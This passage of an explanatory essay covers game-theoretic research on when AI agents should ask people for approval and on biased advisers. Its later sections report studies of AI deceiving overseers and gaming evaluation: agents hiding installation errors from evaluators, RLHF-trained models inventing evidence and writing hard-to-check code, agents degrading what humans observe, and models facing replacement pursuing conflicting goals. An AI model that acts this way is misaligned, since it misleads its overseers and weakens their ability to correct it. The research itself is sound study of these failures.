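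The agent may also ask less often when the principal can't send messages. In another example, she can send one of two messages, which lets the pair take every gain and avoid every loss. Without her message, the agent has to stop in several cases where it would otherwise have acted or asked, and the average payoff falls from 1.3 to 1.

An agent that writes in English has plenty of labels, so communication is more likely to be limited by what its principal has the time to read and the expertise to understand. A correctly labelled request doesn't help someone who doesn't know which operating system she has or what "legacy" means.

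### How much depends on the assumptions

Assuming that feedback is free makes little difference in the File Deletion Game. If every request costs c, always asking is worth 1 − c and asking only about modern code is worth 7/4 − c/2, so a cost widens the gap between the two policies. The agent should keep asking about modern code as long as a request costs less than 2.5. Tong's later model includes a cost of asking and repeated rounds.

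This example doesn't require the principal to be rational either. If she gives the wrong answer one time in ten, always asking averages 0.85 and asking only about modern code averages 1.5. How such errors affect these games in general is an open question. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a person who compares her options after random noise has distorted their values, but in that model the human is the one with private information.

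The limit of one round matters more. If the principal's computer stays the same, her first answer about modern code reveals which version it runs, because she approves such code only on 2.0. From then on, the agent knows everything relevant that she knows, so it doesn't need to ask about such code again unless she upgrades without telling it.

The agent also has to know how common each version is. Running legacy code at once has a positive expected value only if more than a quarter of principals have version 1.0. If nine in ten have version 2.0 but the agent assumes an even split, it will run legacy code and lose an average of 0.6 each time. Asking for the principal's approval wouldn't prevent this, because she doesn't know that the code is legacy.

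The strongest assumption is that the two sides follow a perfectly coordinated plan. Garber and colleagues test how much this matters by studying a principal who relies only on her own observation and infers nothing from the agent's decision to ask. Such a principal may be fairly realistic, since they cite experiments suggesting that people who can't coordinate beforehand reason only a step or two ahead. The results are the same for the two counterexamples about knowledge and the File Deletion Game, because the principal's best answers in them are the ones she would give from her observation alone.

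However, the guarantee that information does no harm no longer holds. In one example, the action is worth +1 in the first of three situations and −4 in the third. In the second it is worth +2 or −3, and only the agent knows which. A principal who can tell all three apart approves only in the first, since the second averages −0.5, and the pair gets an average of 1/3. If she can recognise only the third, she approves in the other two because together they average +0.25. The agent can then ask when the hidden fact is favourable and stop when it isn't, for an average of 1/2. An agent that could choose what she sees would therefore have a reason to show her less. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies this kind of behaviour, which it defines as taking an action that leaves the human with a less informative observation than another available action would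 have.

A principal who does read meaning into requests can do even worse if she reads the wrong one. For example, if she expects the agent to ask only about legacy code, she would approve on version 1.0 and refuse on version 2.0. With an agent that shares this convention, the pair would average 3/4, and neither could do better by changing policy alone. But with an agent that runs legacy code without asking and asks about modern code, she would approve the code that crashes her computer, and the pair would average −3/4.

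Current AI agents make mismatches of this kind with each other. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested pairs of language models in a game where one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. A right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can pay 5 to show the animal, or switch on a light for free. The two can't agree on a code in advance, so the best policy is to pay, which guarantees them 5. But Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat", and GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog". Pairs of different models averaged well below 5. More capable models were not reliably better, but giving the agents a shared written statement of coordination principles led them to pay consistently.

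People may be better at this, at least with partners whose choices carry meaning. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) analysed Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and can give a limited number of hints. Human pairs' plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than the rate calculated for hints that conveyed only their literal content. The pairs came from a website whose community publishes its conventions, so they probably relied on conventions more than casual players do. When people played with one of three AI agents, the difference ranged from 6.2 to 24.1 points and was smallest with the agent that didn't choose its hints by reasoning about intent.

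### What follows for real systems

The counterexamples prove that such cases are possible, but Garber and colleagues leave open whether they are common in practice. The result that carries over most directly is that neither a rational principal nor a shared goal is enough to make constant asking the best policy. An approval step helps only to the extent that the person already knows the facts on which the answer depends or can learn them from the request.

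The results also do not show that an agent should act alone whenever its own calculation favours doing so. Garber and colleagues point out that the model's payoff may omit things the principal cares about. One of these could be getting to make the decision herself. In the File Deletion Game, if being asked about legacy code were worth more than 1.5 to her each time, the agent should always ask.

Even when the payoffs are right, the best plan can be hard to find. Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether any policy pair reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. The problem becomes easy if the principal ignores what a request implies, because her answers are then fixed and the agent only has to respond to them.

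*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten language models short scenarios, such as deleting a file or changing a calendar entry. The models first judged whether a proposed action needed the user's permission, and later did the same tasks with simulated tools. Every model asked less often when acting than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite dropped the most, from 47.5 percent of cases to 4.2 percent. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. But when a written policy settled whether to ask, the three models tested followed it with at least 97 percent accuracy. A developer who has worked out that an agent should run legacy code and ask about modern code would therefore do better to write that down as a rule than to rely on the model's judgement during a task.

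## Why might a person approve an action the agent knows to be harmful?

In the File Deletion Game, the principal gives the same answers whether or not she infers anything from the agent's decision to ask. In one case from Tong's oversight game, published in July 2026, such an inference changes her answer. There, the principal has good reason to approve an action that the agent knows will probably hurt her, even though both want the same outcome.

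### The warehouse

A robot retrieves goods from warehouse shelves under an operator's supervision. The robot has inspected a shelf and knows whether it is damaged. The operator can't tell, but she knows how much a finished retrieval or an accident matters to her.

Software that the players can't change proposes a fast grasp. The agent can carry it out or ask the operator, but unlike the agent in the Off-Switch Game, it can't drop the proposal by itself. If it asks, the operator can let the grasp go ahead or step in. An operator without technical knowledge steps in by refusing the grasp for that round, which is worth 0.

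The value of the grasp combines what each side knows:

f(θ, ω) = Σ P(outcome | ω) × R(outcome | θ)

Here P is the probability of an outcome on a shelf in condition ω, and R is its worth to an operator with preferences θ. In Tong's example, the grasp is worth +430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged. The individual values in this table are invented, but they produce those totals:

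| Outcome | Probability, sound shelf | Probability, damaged shelf | Worth to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean retrieval | 1 | 0.10 | +430 |
| Dropped load | 0 | 0.20 | −215 |
| Toppled stack | 0 | 0.70 | −1,200 |
| Expected value of the grasp | +430 | −840 | |

The operator knows what each kind of shelf would lead to, but not which kind the robot is facing. She gives damage a probability of 0.30, so for her the grasp is worth

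0.70 × 430 + 0.30 × (−840) = 301 − 252 = +49

This is more than the 0 from refusing, so she approves. She would refuse only if her probability of damage, q, were above the point where 430 × (1 − q) = 840 × q, which is q = 430/1,270, or about 0.34. If refusing took effort that she counted as a loss of 50, the threshold would rise to 480/1,270, or about 0.38.

Now suppose the shelf is damaged. The agent knows this but expects her to approve whatever it asks about. Asking would take her time without changing the result, so the agent carries out the grasp, and she loses 840 on average.

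It is reasonable for the operator to approve every grasp, because over many shelves this earns her an average of 49 per proposal, while refusing everything earns nothing. If she knew what the robot knows, she would refuse only the grasps on damaged shelves and earn an average of 301.

A slightly more pessimistic operator would do much better. If she put the probability of damage at 0.35, the expected value of the grasp to her would be −14.5, so she would refuse any request. An agent that expects this asks about damaged shelves, where her refusal helps, and goes ahead without asking on sound ones, where her refusal would prevent a good retrieval. She avoids the accidents even though she infers nothing from the agent's requests.

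### When a request counts as evidence

Suppose instead that the agent asks only if the shelf is damaged, and that the operator knows this rule. A request now raises her probability of damage from 0.30 to 1. The grasp is then worth −840 to her, so she refuses. This is a *credible request*, one that the principal rightly treats as evidence about what the agent knows.

The agent still has to consider whether a request is worth its cost, because it doesn't know how much she minds an accident. Tong's game includes a second kind of operator, who loses nothing from the grasp even on a damaged shelf, perhaps because the goods are going to be scrapped anyway. Let b be the probability the agent gives to the first kind, and let each request cost 100. On a damaged shelf, asking is worthwhile if

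b × 840 > 100

that is, if b is above about 0.12. If the two kinds of operator are equally likely, each request about a damaged shelf gains 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320. Since 30 percent of shelves are damaged, the average gain is 0.30 × 320 = 96 per proposal, compared with never asking.

This calculation doesn't use the operator's threshold of 0.34, and how common damage is affects only the size of the gain. If one shelf in a hundred were damaged, the average gain would fall to 3.2, but the agent should still ask about the damaged shelf whenever b is above 0.12. Tong therefore attributes the 0.34 threshold to the requests' lack of credibility, not to the facts of the warehouse.

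If the agent asks about every shelf, the operator can't learn anything about the risk of damage from a request. Her estimate of the probability of damage stays at 0.30, so she approves, and each request wastes 100. This would happen even if she never got tired of answering.

The agent's requests can still serve as a warning if some are false alarms. With these payoffs, the operator should refuse as long as more than about 34 percent of requests concern damaged shelves, or just under two false alarms for each real one. If 30 percent of shelves are damaged, the agent could ask about roughly 83 percent of the sound ones before she started approving again, but if only 1 percent are damaged, that limit falls to about 2 percent. An agent that guards against rare dangers therefore has to raise false alarms in a much smaller share of safe cases.

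Asking the operator stops being worthwhile before the operator stops refusing. A false alarm loses the team 100 and, half the time, a retrieval worth 430, so the average loss is 315. A real alarm gains the team 320. The team would do better without any requests once false alarms slightly outnumber real ones.

*The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (2019) models a similar problem, in which an authority can order an evacuation and people decide whether to obey. Better detection of threats can restore obedience if people know about it. Making orders more burdensome to give can also restore it, because an authority that has seen only weak signs of danger then has no reason to give one. By the same logic, making it as easy as possible for an agent to send requests may have a drawback.

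The operator and the robot also have to agree on what a request means. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) analyses a coordination game with two equilibria in which messages carry information, each with its own code. In a third equilibrium, the sender sends the same message whatever it knows. The paper argues that this third equilibrium is more reasonable to expect if nobody announces a code beforehand, because it avoids the risk of misreading. A developer who wants credible requests should therefore tell the operator in advance that the robot asks only when it has found damage.

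If the agent could drop the grasp by itself, as in the Off-Switch Game, it could also prevent the accident that way. This would avoid the loss of 100 from making a request, but the second kind of operator would lose a retrieval she wanted. If both kinds of operator are equally likely, asking is better only if the retrieval is worth more than 200 to her.

### Whether people draw the inference

Tong calls the rule in which the operator ignores the meaning of a request "behaviorally natural". Players make a closely related mistake in a *cursed equilibrium*, an economic concept that Eyster and Rabin introduced in 2005, by overlooking how other players' actions depend on what those players know. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) shows that such a player reasons correctly, but about a game in which payoffs averaged over the hidden states replace the true ones. An operator makes the same mistake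 by valuing every grasp at +49, whether or not the robot has asked about it.

Experiments suggest that this mistake is common, but much less so when people see the evidence before they decide. In *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, Esponda and Vespa (2012) had each participant vote with two computers on whether a ball drawn from a jar was red or blue. Only the computers could see the ball, and the participant won $2 if the majority was right. Both computers voted red if the ball was red, and each voted blue with a known probability if it was blue. They could therefore disagree only if the ball was blue. Since the participant's vote mattered only when the computers disagreed, voting blue was always best.

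Of the participants who received no feedback between rounds, 79 percent failed to vote this way. Detailed feedback reduced the failure rate to 50 percent. In another version, new participants saw the computers' votes before casting their own, and only 22 percent failed. Those who succeeded then voted without seeing the computers' votes, and 79 percent of them failed.

An operator who chooses a setting such as "approve all retrievals" is in a similar position to the participants who couldn't see the votes. Her choice matters only when the robot asks, and she has to imagine those cases to see what they imply. An operator who answers each request as it arrives sees the evidence before she decides. In Cohen and Li's *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022), players neglect what hypothetical events would imply but learn from events they observe, so the theory predicts that the second operator would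 interpret the request correctly.

That prediction depends on her knowing what prompts the robot to ask. Esponda and Vespa told participants exactly how the computers would vote, but a real operator may have only a vague idea of what triggers a request. Even knowing the rule may not be enough. *Cursed Rationalizability* cites a 2025 experiment by Nagel and colleagues in which people bid against computers that copied the participants' own past behaviour. The results were evidence against the idea that cursed players simply hold false beliefs about how their opponents act.

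In *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2024), participants estimated how likely it was that a computer had selected each of two bags, based on the colour of a ball drawn from the selected bag. Some saw the ball before estimating. Others estimated in advance, supposing the ball was a particular colour, and their estimates were over 50 percent further from the correct probability than those of the first group. They tended to infer too little from the colour, and the operator makes the same kind of mistake.

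Clearer wording can help people who have to decide in advance. According to Niederle and Vespa's review *Cognitive Limitations* (2023), about 15 percent of participants voted optimally in one version of the ball experiment, compared with 54 percent when the instructions stated explicitly that a participant's vote would count only if the computers disagreed. A settings page could similarly remind the operator that her choice applies only to grasps the robot asks about, and that it asks only after finding damage. But nearly half still chose wrongly with the clearer instructions, so showing her the request before she decides is probably safer.

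### What the operator learns over time

If the robot keeps working at the same shelf, the operator can learn from the results that fast retrievals end in dropped loads, even if she doesn't understand shelves. In the warehouse example, sound shelves never cause accidents, so the first accident proves that the shelf is damaged. On a damaged shelf, each grasp causes an accident with probability 0.9, so she finds out after 1.1 grasps on average, at an average total cost of about 933.

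The operator learns more slowly that a shelf is damaged when sound shelves cause accidents too. Tong measures her learning in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the shelf is damaged. Let L be the distance between her current log-odds and the level at which she would start refusing. If the shelf is damaged, let η be the average amount by which one result moves her towards that level, and M the largest amount by which a single result can do so. The expected number of grasps before she would refuse is then between L/η and (L + M)/η.

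For example, suppose accidents follow 20 percent of grasps on a damaged shelf and 10 percent on a sound one. If a clean retrieval gains 1,700 and an accident loses 11,000, the expected values are the same as before, +430 per grasp on a sound shelf and −840 on a damaged one. Suppose the shelf is damaged. An operator who initially gives that a probability of 0.30 approves between 4 and 20 grasps on average before refusing. If she starts at 0.01, she approves between 88 and 104, and loses an average of 840 on each. Because she approves every grasp until then, the agent learns nothing about whether she minds using a damaged shelf.

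The agent can speed this up by asking before the operator is ready to refuse. In this part of Tong's analysis, she chooses her response before seeing whether the agent has asked, so a request affects her choices only from the next round. The first request therefore costs 100 and doesn't prevent the accident. But if she knows that the agent asks only about damaged shelves, she refuses from then on.

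Tong compares asking in every round with never asking. Asking is better if b is above 0.12/γ, where γ, a number below 1, is the weight the team gives each round relative to the one before. With γ at 0.9, the threshold is about 0.13, and asking in every round is worth 2,780 more than never asking if both kinds of operator are equally likely.

Tong does not settle whether asking early is better than waiting for the results to convince the operator. With the warehouse figures, waiting is better. An accident will probably alert her by the next round, so an early request gains only about 32 on average and loses 100. But when damage is rare and accidents are weak evidence, an early request can prevent a hundred harmful grasps.

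These calculations assume that the shelf and the operator's preferences never change. If a shelf could become damaged after a hundred clean retrievals, her memory of those retrievals would wrongly reassure her. Only beliefs carry over between rounds of the game, so a toppled stack doesn't block the aisle in the next round and a refused retrieval doesn't leave an order waiting. Tong chose this simplification to get exact answers for a single round, and leaves the best policy over many rounds as an open problem.

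An earlier model suggests that a good policy could be hard to find by trial and error. In *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, Bordt (2020) treats the human and the machine as two players who both must learn, and proves a limit on how well a machine can learn to advise someone who has private information or whose decisions it doesn't fully understand. A simple coordination strategy comes close to the best possible worst-case guarantee.

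### The same interface without private information

Tong took the interface from Overman and Bayati's *The Oversight Game* (2025). In that game, the agent also chooses between acting and asking while the human chooses between trusting and stepping in, and the human can't override an agent that acts. The physical situation carries over from step to step, unlike in Tong's game, but both players can see it. The paper is about where to use limited human attention.

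Overman and Bayati prove that, under two conditions, if the agent gains by switching from asking to acting in some situation, the human doesn't lose. The first condition is that the game has a potential function, a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes behaviour. The potential therefore rises when the agent gains from the switch. The human's payoff is this potential plus a remainder that depends only on what the agent does. The second condition is that the switch doesn't lower the remainder, which rules out, for example, a human who values being consulted for its own sake. Both conditions hold when the human and the agent share a payoff.

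The guarantee takes the human's behaviour as given, so it would not prevent the accident in the warehouse. If the operator approves everything, an agent that stops asking saves 100 per request and leaves her no worse off, as the theorem guarantees. But she still loses 840 on each damaged shelf. She can avoid that loss only if the agent starts asking selectively and she starts refusing, because neither change helps without the other.

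The paper tests the game in a simulated grid where lava has appeared on the agent's usual route. When the human steps in, the agent makes a random safe move. During training, entries into lava fell from about 15 percent to zero, and the two players learned to ask and step in about 28 percent of the time.

In a more realistic test, two language models learned the roles of agent and human in tasks such as giving party guests access to a smart lock. On tasks not used in training, the agent asked the human in 99.4 percent of risky situations and 3.9 percent of safe ones, and the model in the human's role stepped in at nearly the same rates. However, both models read a description of the situation, and stepping in after a request always avoided the harm. The experiment therefore shows that two models can learn to coordinate when both can recognise the danger, which the warehouse operator cannot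 do.

According to a summary for general readers, *The Oversight Game* is motivated by the problem that people who receive too many requests stop giving useful responses. But its model only applies a fixed penalty to each request, so the hundredth answer is as useful as the first. In Tong's game, too many requests do harm even if the operator considers each one carefully, because the requests no longer distinguish damaged shelves from sound ones.

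Overman and Bayati also consider players whose payoffs differ slightly. If each player's reward at every step is within κ of a shared reward, a switch to acting that benefits the agent can lower the human's payoff by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9 and κ at 5, this limit is 200.

Tong's results assume that the robot and the operator have identical payoffs. The robot's developer might instead earn a fee for every grasp the robot carried out, successful or not, and build the robot to count that fee as a gain. A fee above 640 would outweigh the benefit of asking about a damaged shelf, so the robot would go ahead without asking. The operator could then no longer assume that a shelf was sound because the robot hadn't asked about it.

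## What changes when the agent gains from being accepted?

A fee per grasp, as in the warehouse, rewards the agent for acting regardless of what the action is worth to the person. Training on people's approval can create a similar bias even without a fee. The agent and the person then no longer share the same payoff, so the person has to account for the agent's interest in being accepted when reading its messages and proposals.

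*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that unequal information does no harm by itself, because agents report truthfully when their incentives match the principal's. This seems too optimistic given the File Deletion Game and the warehouse, where the agent couldn't simply report what it knew. But different goals add a problem that a better communication channel won't solve, because an agent that can tell the principal everything may still gain by telling her less.

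### How much a biased agent can tell her

Suppose an agent advises a principal on a hotel in a city she doesn't know. The right amount for her to spend above the cheapest room's price is between $0 and $100 a night, with every amount equally likely. The agent has worked out this amount from the location and the noise, and she hasn't. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between what she spends and that side's ideal amount. The agent earns a commission, so its ideal is always $5 above hers, and she knows this.

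An exact figure from the agent would be useless to the person. If she believed it, an agent that knew the right amount was $30 would report $35. If she subtracted $5 to correct for this, the agent would do better to report $40.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, prove that a biased sender can still convey which of several ranges contains the truth, and nothing finer. With two messages, say "modest" and "generous", the principal spends the midpoint of whichever range the agent reports. Let x be the boundary between the ranges and b the bias, both in dollars. She spends x/2 after "modest" and (100 + x)/2 after "generous". When the right amount is exactly x, the agent must be indifferent between the messages, or else it would gain by switching in nearby cases. Its ideal at that point, x + b, therefore lies halfway between her two responses:

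x + b = ½ × [x/2 + (100 + x)/2] = 25 + x/2

which gives x = 50 − 2b. With a bias of $5 the boundary is $40, and she spends $20 or $70. An agent that knows the right amount is $30 would like her to spend $35, but $20 is closer to that than $70 is, so it has no reason to exaggerate. The messages are believable because they are so coarse.

Each extra dollar of bias lowers the boundary by two dollars. The last column shows her typical error, the square root of the average squared distance from her ideal.

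| Agent's bias | Boundary | Spending after "modest" | Spending after "generous" | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50 | $25 | $75 | $14.4 |
| $5 | $40 | $20 | $70 | $15.3 |
| $10 | $30 | $15 | $65 | $17.6 |
| $20 | $10 | $5 | $55 | $24.7 |
| $25 | $0 | none | $50 | $28.9 |

As the bias grows, "generous" covers more cases and so tells her less. At $25 the agent would send it every time, and she learns nothing. (With no bias at all, the agent could simply state the figure, so the first row is only for comparison.)

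A small bias allows more than two messages. The number of ranges, N, must satisfy 2N(N − 1)b < 100. With a bias of $5, there can be at most three ranges, with boundaries at about $13 and $47, and her typical error falls to $12.6. With a bias of $1, there can be at most seven. Crawford and Sobel show that, before the sender learns the facts, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most ranges. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects an error in their original proof that such equilibria exist, without changing the result.

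Oddly, an unreliable channel can help. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) studies the same kind of example, but a random message sometimes replaces the one the sender chose. For almost every level of bias, a small enough amount of this noise can raise welfare. The paper recounts an older example by the economist Roger Myerson, in which the sender releases a carrier pigeon in only one of two situations, and the pigeon arrives only half the time. If no pigeon arrives, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent. Both sides end up better off than they could be with a reliable pigeon. Developers seem unlikely to scramble approval requests on purpose, though.

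### Listening or delegating

The principal could also stop asking for advice and let the agent book whatever hotel it prefers. She would then overspend by exactly $5 each time, a smaller error than the $12.6 that results from the best possible advice.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) finds more generally that a principal prefers to delegate the decision unless the conflict of interest is large relative to her uncertainty. In the hotel example, delegating is better until the bias reaches about $28.9, her typical error when she decides with no information. When the bias is between $25 and $28.9, she shouldn't believe anything the agent tells her about the right amount, but she should still let it choose. Discounting its advice loses information, which hurts her more in this range than the bias in its choice, the only loss from delegating.

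Dessein also finds that keeping a veto typically lowers the principal's expected payoff unless the conflict is extreme. This counts against approval prompts, which are vetoes, but it may not fully apply to them. The result comes from models in which the decision can take many values, like the hotel budget, and only the agent has private information. A person answering an approval prompt usually has just two choices and often knows something the agent doesn't.

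*Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) changes both assumptions. It starts with an uninformed principal who can only accept or reject a project. The project is either good or bad. The agent has imperfect evidence about which, and gets a bonus if the principal accepts a good project.

Here is an example with invented payoffs. A purchase gains the principal 40 if it turns out well and costs her 60 if it doesn't. After looking at the evidence, the agent gives a good result a probability s, and every value of s from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Without advice she refuses, because the average purchase is worth −10. The agent counts the same gains and losses as she does, plus a commission b that it keeps only if the purchase turns out well. It therefore recommends buying when

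s × (40 + b) > (1 − s) × 60

that is, when s is above 60/(100 + b). If she follows every recommendation, the results are:

| Commission | Agent recommends when s is above | Share of bad purchases she approves | Average value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 16% | 8.0 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 25% | 7.5 |
| 80 | 0.33 | 44% | 4.4 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 64% | 0 |

The person should follow the agent's recommendations until its commission reaches five times her own gain from a good purchase, and refuse everything beyond that point. Because she can only accept or refuse, she can't respond to a slanted recommendation by buying a little less. As long as the recommendations are worth following, she loses exactly as much from the slant as she would from delegating the decision to the agent.

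A principal with evidence of her own does better by keeping the decision than by delegating it. She ignores the agent when her evidence is strong either way and follows its advice only when her evidence is inconclusive. In the inconclusive cases, listening to the agent is as good for her as delegating if it can say only "accept" or "reject", and strictly better if it can also send a third, intermediate message. Garfagnini and colleagues mention another model, by Marino (2007), in which a veto can be better than delegation even when the agent's bias is small, because it deters the agent from proposing some poor projects.

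In that model, the principal and the agent both have evidence about whether the project is good. A traveller who wants the morning at home instead has private knowledge of her own wishes. This difference seems to strengthen the case for her keeping the decision, since the agent couldn't learn what she wants from evidence about flights.

Whether the agent advises or decides may also affect what it learns. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an article in the *American Economic Review*, considers an expert who chooses what information to gather. If the expert will make the decision, he learns which action is best for himself. If he can only advise, the decision-maker discounts advice based on that kind of information, so in some settings the expert gathers information that is equally useful to both of them. An AI agent that needs a person's approval might, for the same reason,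 look up what matters to that person.

### Refusing a good proposal

So far the principal has been unsure how good the proposal is. Even if she could check everything about it, including the price, the timing and the agent's commission, she still wouldn't know which other options the agent found and withheld.

Armstrong and Vickers analyse this case in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (2010). The principal announces in advance which projects she will accept. The agent then looks at the projects available and picks the permitted one that is best for itself.

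The following example shows why she may refuse a proposal that would benefit her. It is adapted from the 2008 working-paper version, with the numbers rescaled and flights as the options. The agent finds two flights. Each is equally likely to be convenient, worth 100 to her and 50 to the agent, or awkward, worth 10 to her and 90 to the agent.

| Flights the agent finds | Probability | She accepts either kind | She accepts only convenient flights |
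|---|---|---|---|
| Two convenient | 1/4 | 100 | 100 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 10 | 100 |
| Two awkward | 1/4 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | | 32.5 | 75 |

In a quarter of cases, she loses a flight worth 10 because of her rule. In half of all cases, the rule makes the agent propose the convenient flight instead of the awkward one, which gains her 90. If she judged each awkward flight on its merits, she would accept it, since 10 is better than nothing, but the agent would then propose awkward flights far more often.

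The rule helps the person only because the agent can choose between flights. If the agent always found just one flight, accepting either kind would average 55, and accepting only convenient ones would average 50.

Armstrong and Vickers prove that when an agent sometimes has more than one project to choose from, the principal should forbid some projects that would benefit her. If she starts by accepting anything that leaves her better off and then raises her standard very slightly, she gives up only projects that were worth almost nothing to her. In return, the agent will sometimes propose another permitted project instead, which is probably worth much more to her.

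Her standard should also rise with the agent's gain from the project. In one of their cases, projects are worth from −100 to +100 to her and from 0 to 100 to the agent (again rescaled), with no link between the two. The number of projects varies randomly around an average of two, and she doesn't care about the agent's gain for its own sake. If the agent gains nothing from a project, she should accept it as long as it is worth more than 0 to her. If the agent gains 50, it should be worth at least 20 to her, and if the agent gains 100, at least 33. With an average of ten projects instead of two, the last figure rises to 71. Knowing the size of the commission therefore helps her even when she can see the fare and the timetable, because it indicates how likely the agent was to prefer this option over one that was better for her.

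If the agent tends to gain more when she gains more, she can be less strict. The flights are an extreme case of the opposite, since the agent earns most from the ones she likes least.

All this depends on *commitment*, meaning that she sticks to the rule even when breaking it would be better for her at the time. Suppose the agent reports that it found only awkward flights. That may well be true, and she would gain 10 by accepting one. But if the agent expects her to give in, it will also make that report when it has found a convenient flight. A restriction in the agent's settings is probably easier to keep than a resolution to be firm each time.

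The person can ask for every option. If she knows that the agent has found exactly two flights, she can insist on seeing both, but if she doesn't know the number, the agent can leave one out. Armstrong and Vickers also warn that an agent might invent extra options. For example, it might list two hotels only to make a third look good.

She could also accept awkward flights at random. Suppose she accepts half of them and the agent loses its other option if she refuses. An agent with one flight of each kind can get 50 for certain from the convenient one or an average of 45 from the awkward one, so it proposes the convenient one. Her average rises from 75 to 76.25. Armstrong and Vickers doubt that anyone could commit to such a scheme in practice.

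The advice changes if finding options takes effort, because a very strict principal may leave the agent with too little reason to search. In the second half of the working paper, the principal may do best to accept some proposals that leave her slightly worse off, so that the agent keeps searching.

### How training can create the bias

A commission is written in a contract, so the principal can at least ask about it. But an AI system can also acquire a bias during training. Rauba and colleagues point to simulations from 2025 in which models that faced replacement pursued goals that conflicted with their assigned ones. A bias towards being accepted can arise without such a conflict, because developers often train models on people's approval.

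Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, model an AI adviser whose payoff depends on the conversation and the facts but not on what happens afterwards. The user can veto any action. If the adviser is scored on how helpful it seems at the time, it gains by dwelling on surprisingly good or bad features of an option, even when those features aren't representative. Immorlica and colleagues show that a rational user may then get no benefit from the adviser, even though everything it tells her is accurate. One way to reduce the problem would be to ask users for their verdict after they have seen the results.

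The usual method of training on approval is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare pairs of the AI's outputs and choose the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the AI is then trained to produce outputs that this model predicts people will prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that when evaluators see only part of what the AI did, RLHF with enough comparisons favours whatever looks best to them, given what they can see and what they believe about the rest.

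In their main example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its graphics chips. The evaluator sees only a log. The agent can install CUDA normally, install it with a command that keeps error messages out of the log, or skip it. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure.

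Suppose that the installation works half the time and that the evaluator, on seeing no mention of CUDA, gives a hidden failure a probability of one third. With invented values, the outcomes are:

| What happens | True value | What the log shows | Evaluator's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | +6 | Success | +6 |
| It fails, with the error visible | −4 | An error | −4 |
| It fails, with the error hidden | −6 | Nothing | −2 |
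| The agent skips it | 0 | Nothing | −2 |

A hidden failure is worse than a visible one because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Installing normally has a true average value of (6 − 4)/2 = +1, and the evaluator rates it correctly. Installing with errors hidden has a true average value of (6 − 6)/2 = 0, but the evaluator's ratings average (6 − 2)/2 = +2. Training therefore teaches the agent to hide errors, unless the evaluator thinks a hidden failure is more than two-thirds likely when it sees no mention of CUDA.

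Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when evaluators overestimate an agent's results more than those of the truly best policy and also rate the agent more highly than that policy. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend anything.

The other failure is *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up real value so that evaluators will underestimate its work less. Suppose the agent installs NumPy, a numerical package. By default, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log. The agent can choose a verbose setting that proves the installation worked but fills the log with unwanted text. Say a quiet success is worth 5 to the user, a verbose one 4 and no installation 0. If the evaluator sees no mention of NumPy and thinks the chance that it is installed is below 80 percent, she rates the quiet success below 4. The agent then learns to produce long logs, whereas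 a more trusting evaluator would encourage it to hide errors.

Lang and colleagues prove that this holds generally when what the evaluators see is fully determined by what happened. If RLHF settles on a policy that isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best to the evaluators, then the learned policy shows at least one of the two failures.

The evaluator in the CUDA example makes much the same mistake as the warehouse operator who infers nothing from a request. Once the agent always hides errors, a log with no mention of CUDA means that the installation failed. An evaluator who knew that would rate the outcome at −6, and the agent would no longer gain by hiding errors. Lang and colleagues confirm that the problem disappears if the evaluator knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly from that knowledge, but they consider this unrealistic.

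In three of four small simulated cases, building the evaluator's limited view into the training produced the truly best behaviour when ordinary RLHF had not. In the fourth, a version of the CUDA example, the agent still hid errors. The log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so even with a correct model of the evaluator, no number of comparisons can show whether users mind the hiding when the installation succeeds.

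An early experiment found a similar effect in real language models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models either to answer a question about a long passage and argue for the answer, or to write a program. Human evaluators judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program.

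After RLHF, evaluators approved the programs 14.3 percentage points more often. They approved the answers 6.0 or 9.4 points more often, depending on the source of the human judgements used in training. The outputs were hardly more correct. Evaluators also became worse at catching errors. With one source of judgements, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points.

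The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence for wrong answers, and to write programs that were harder to read and passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run. The second result is partly due to the training reward. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train on, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. However, that reward agreed with human judgement nearly as well as evaluators agreed with each other.

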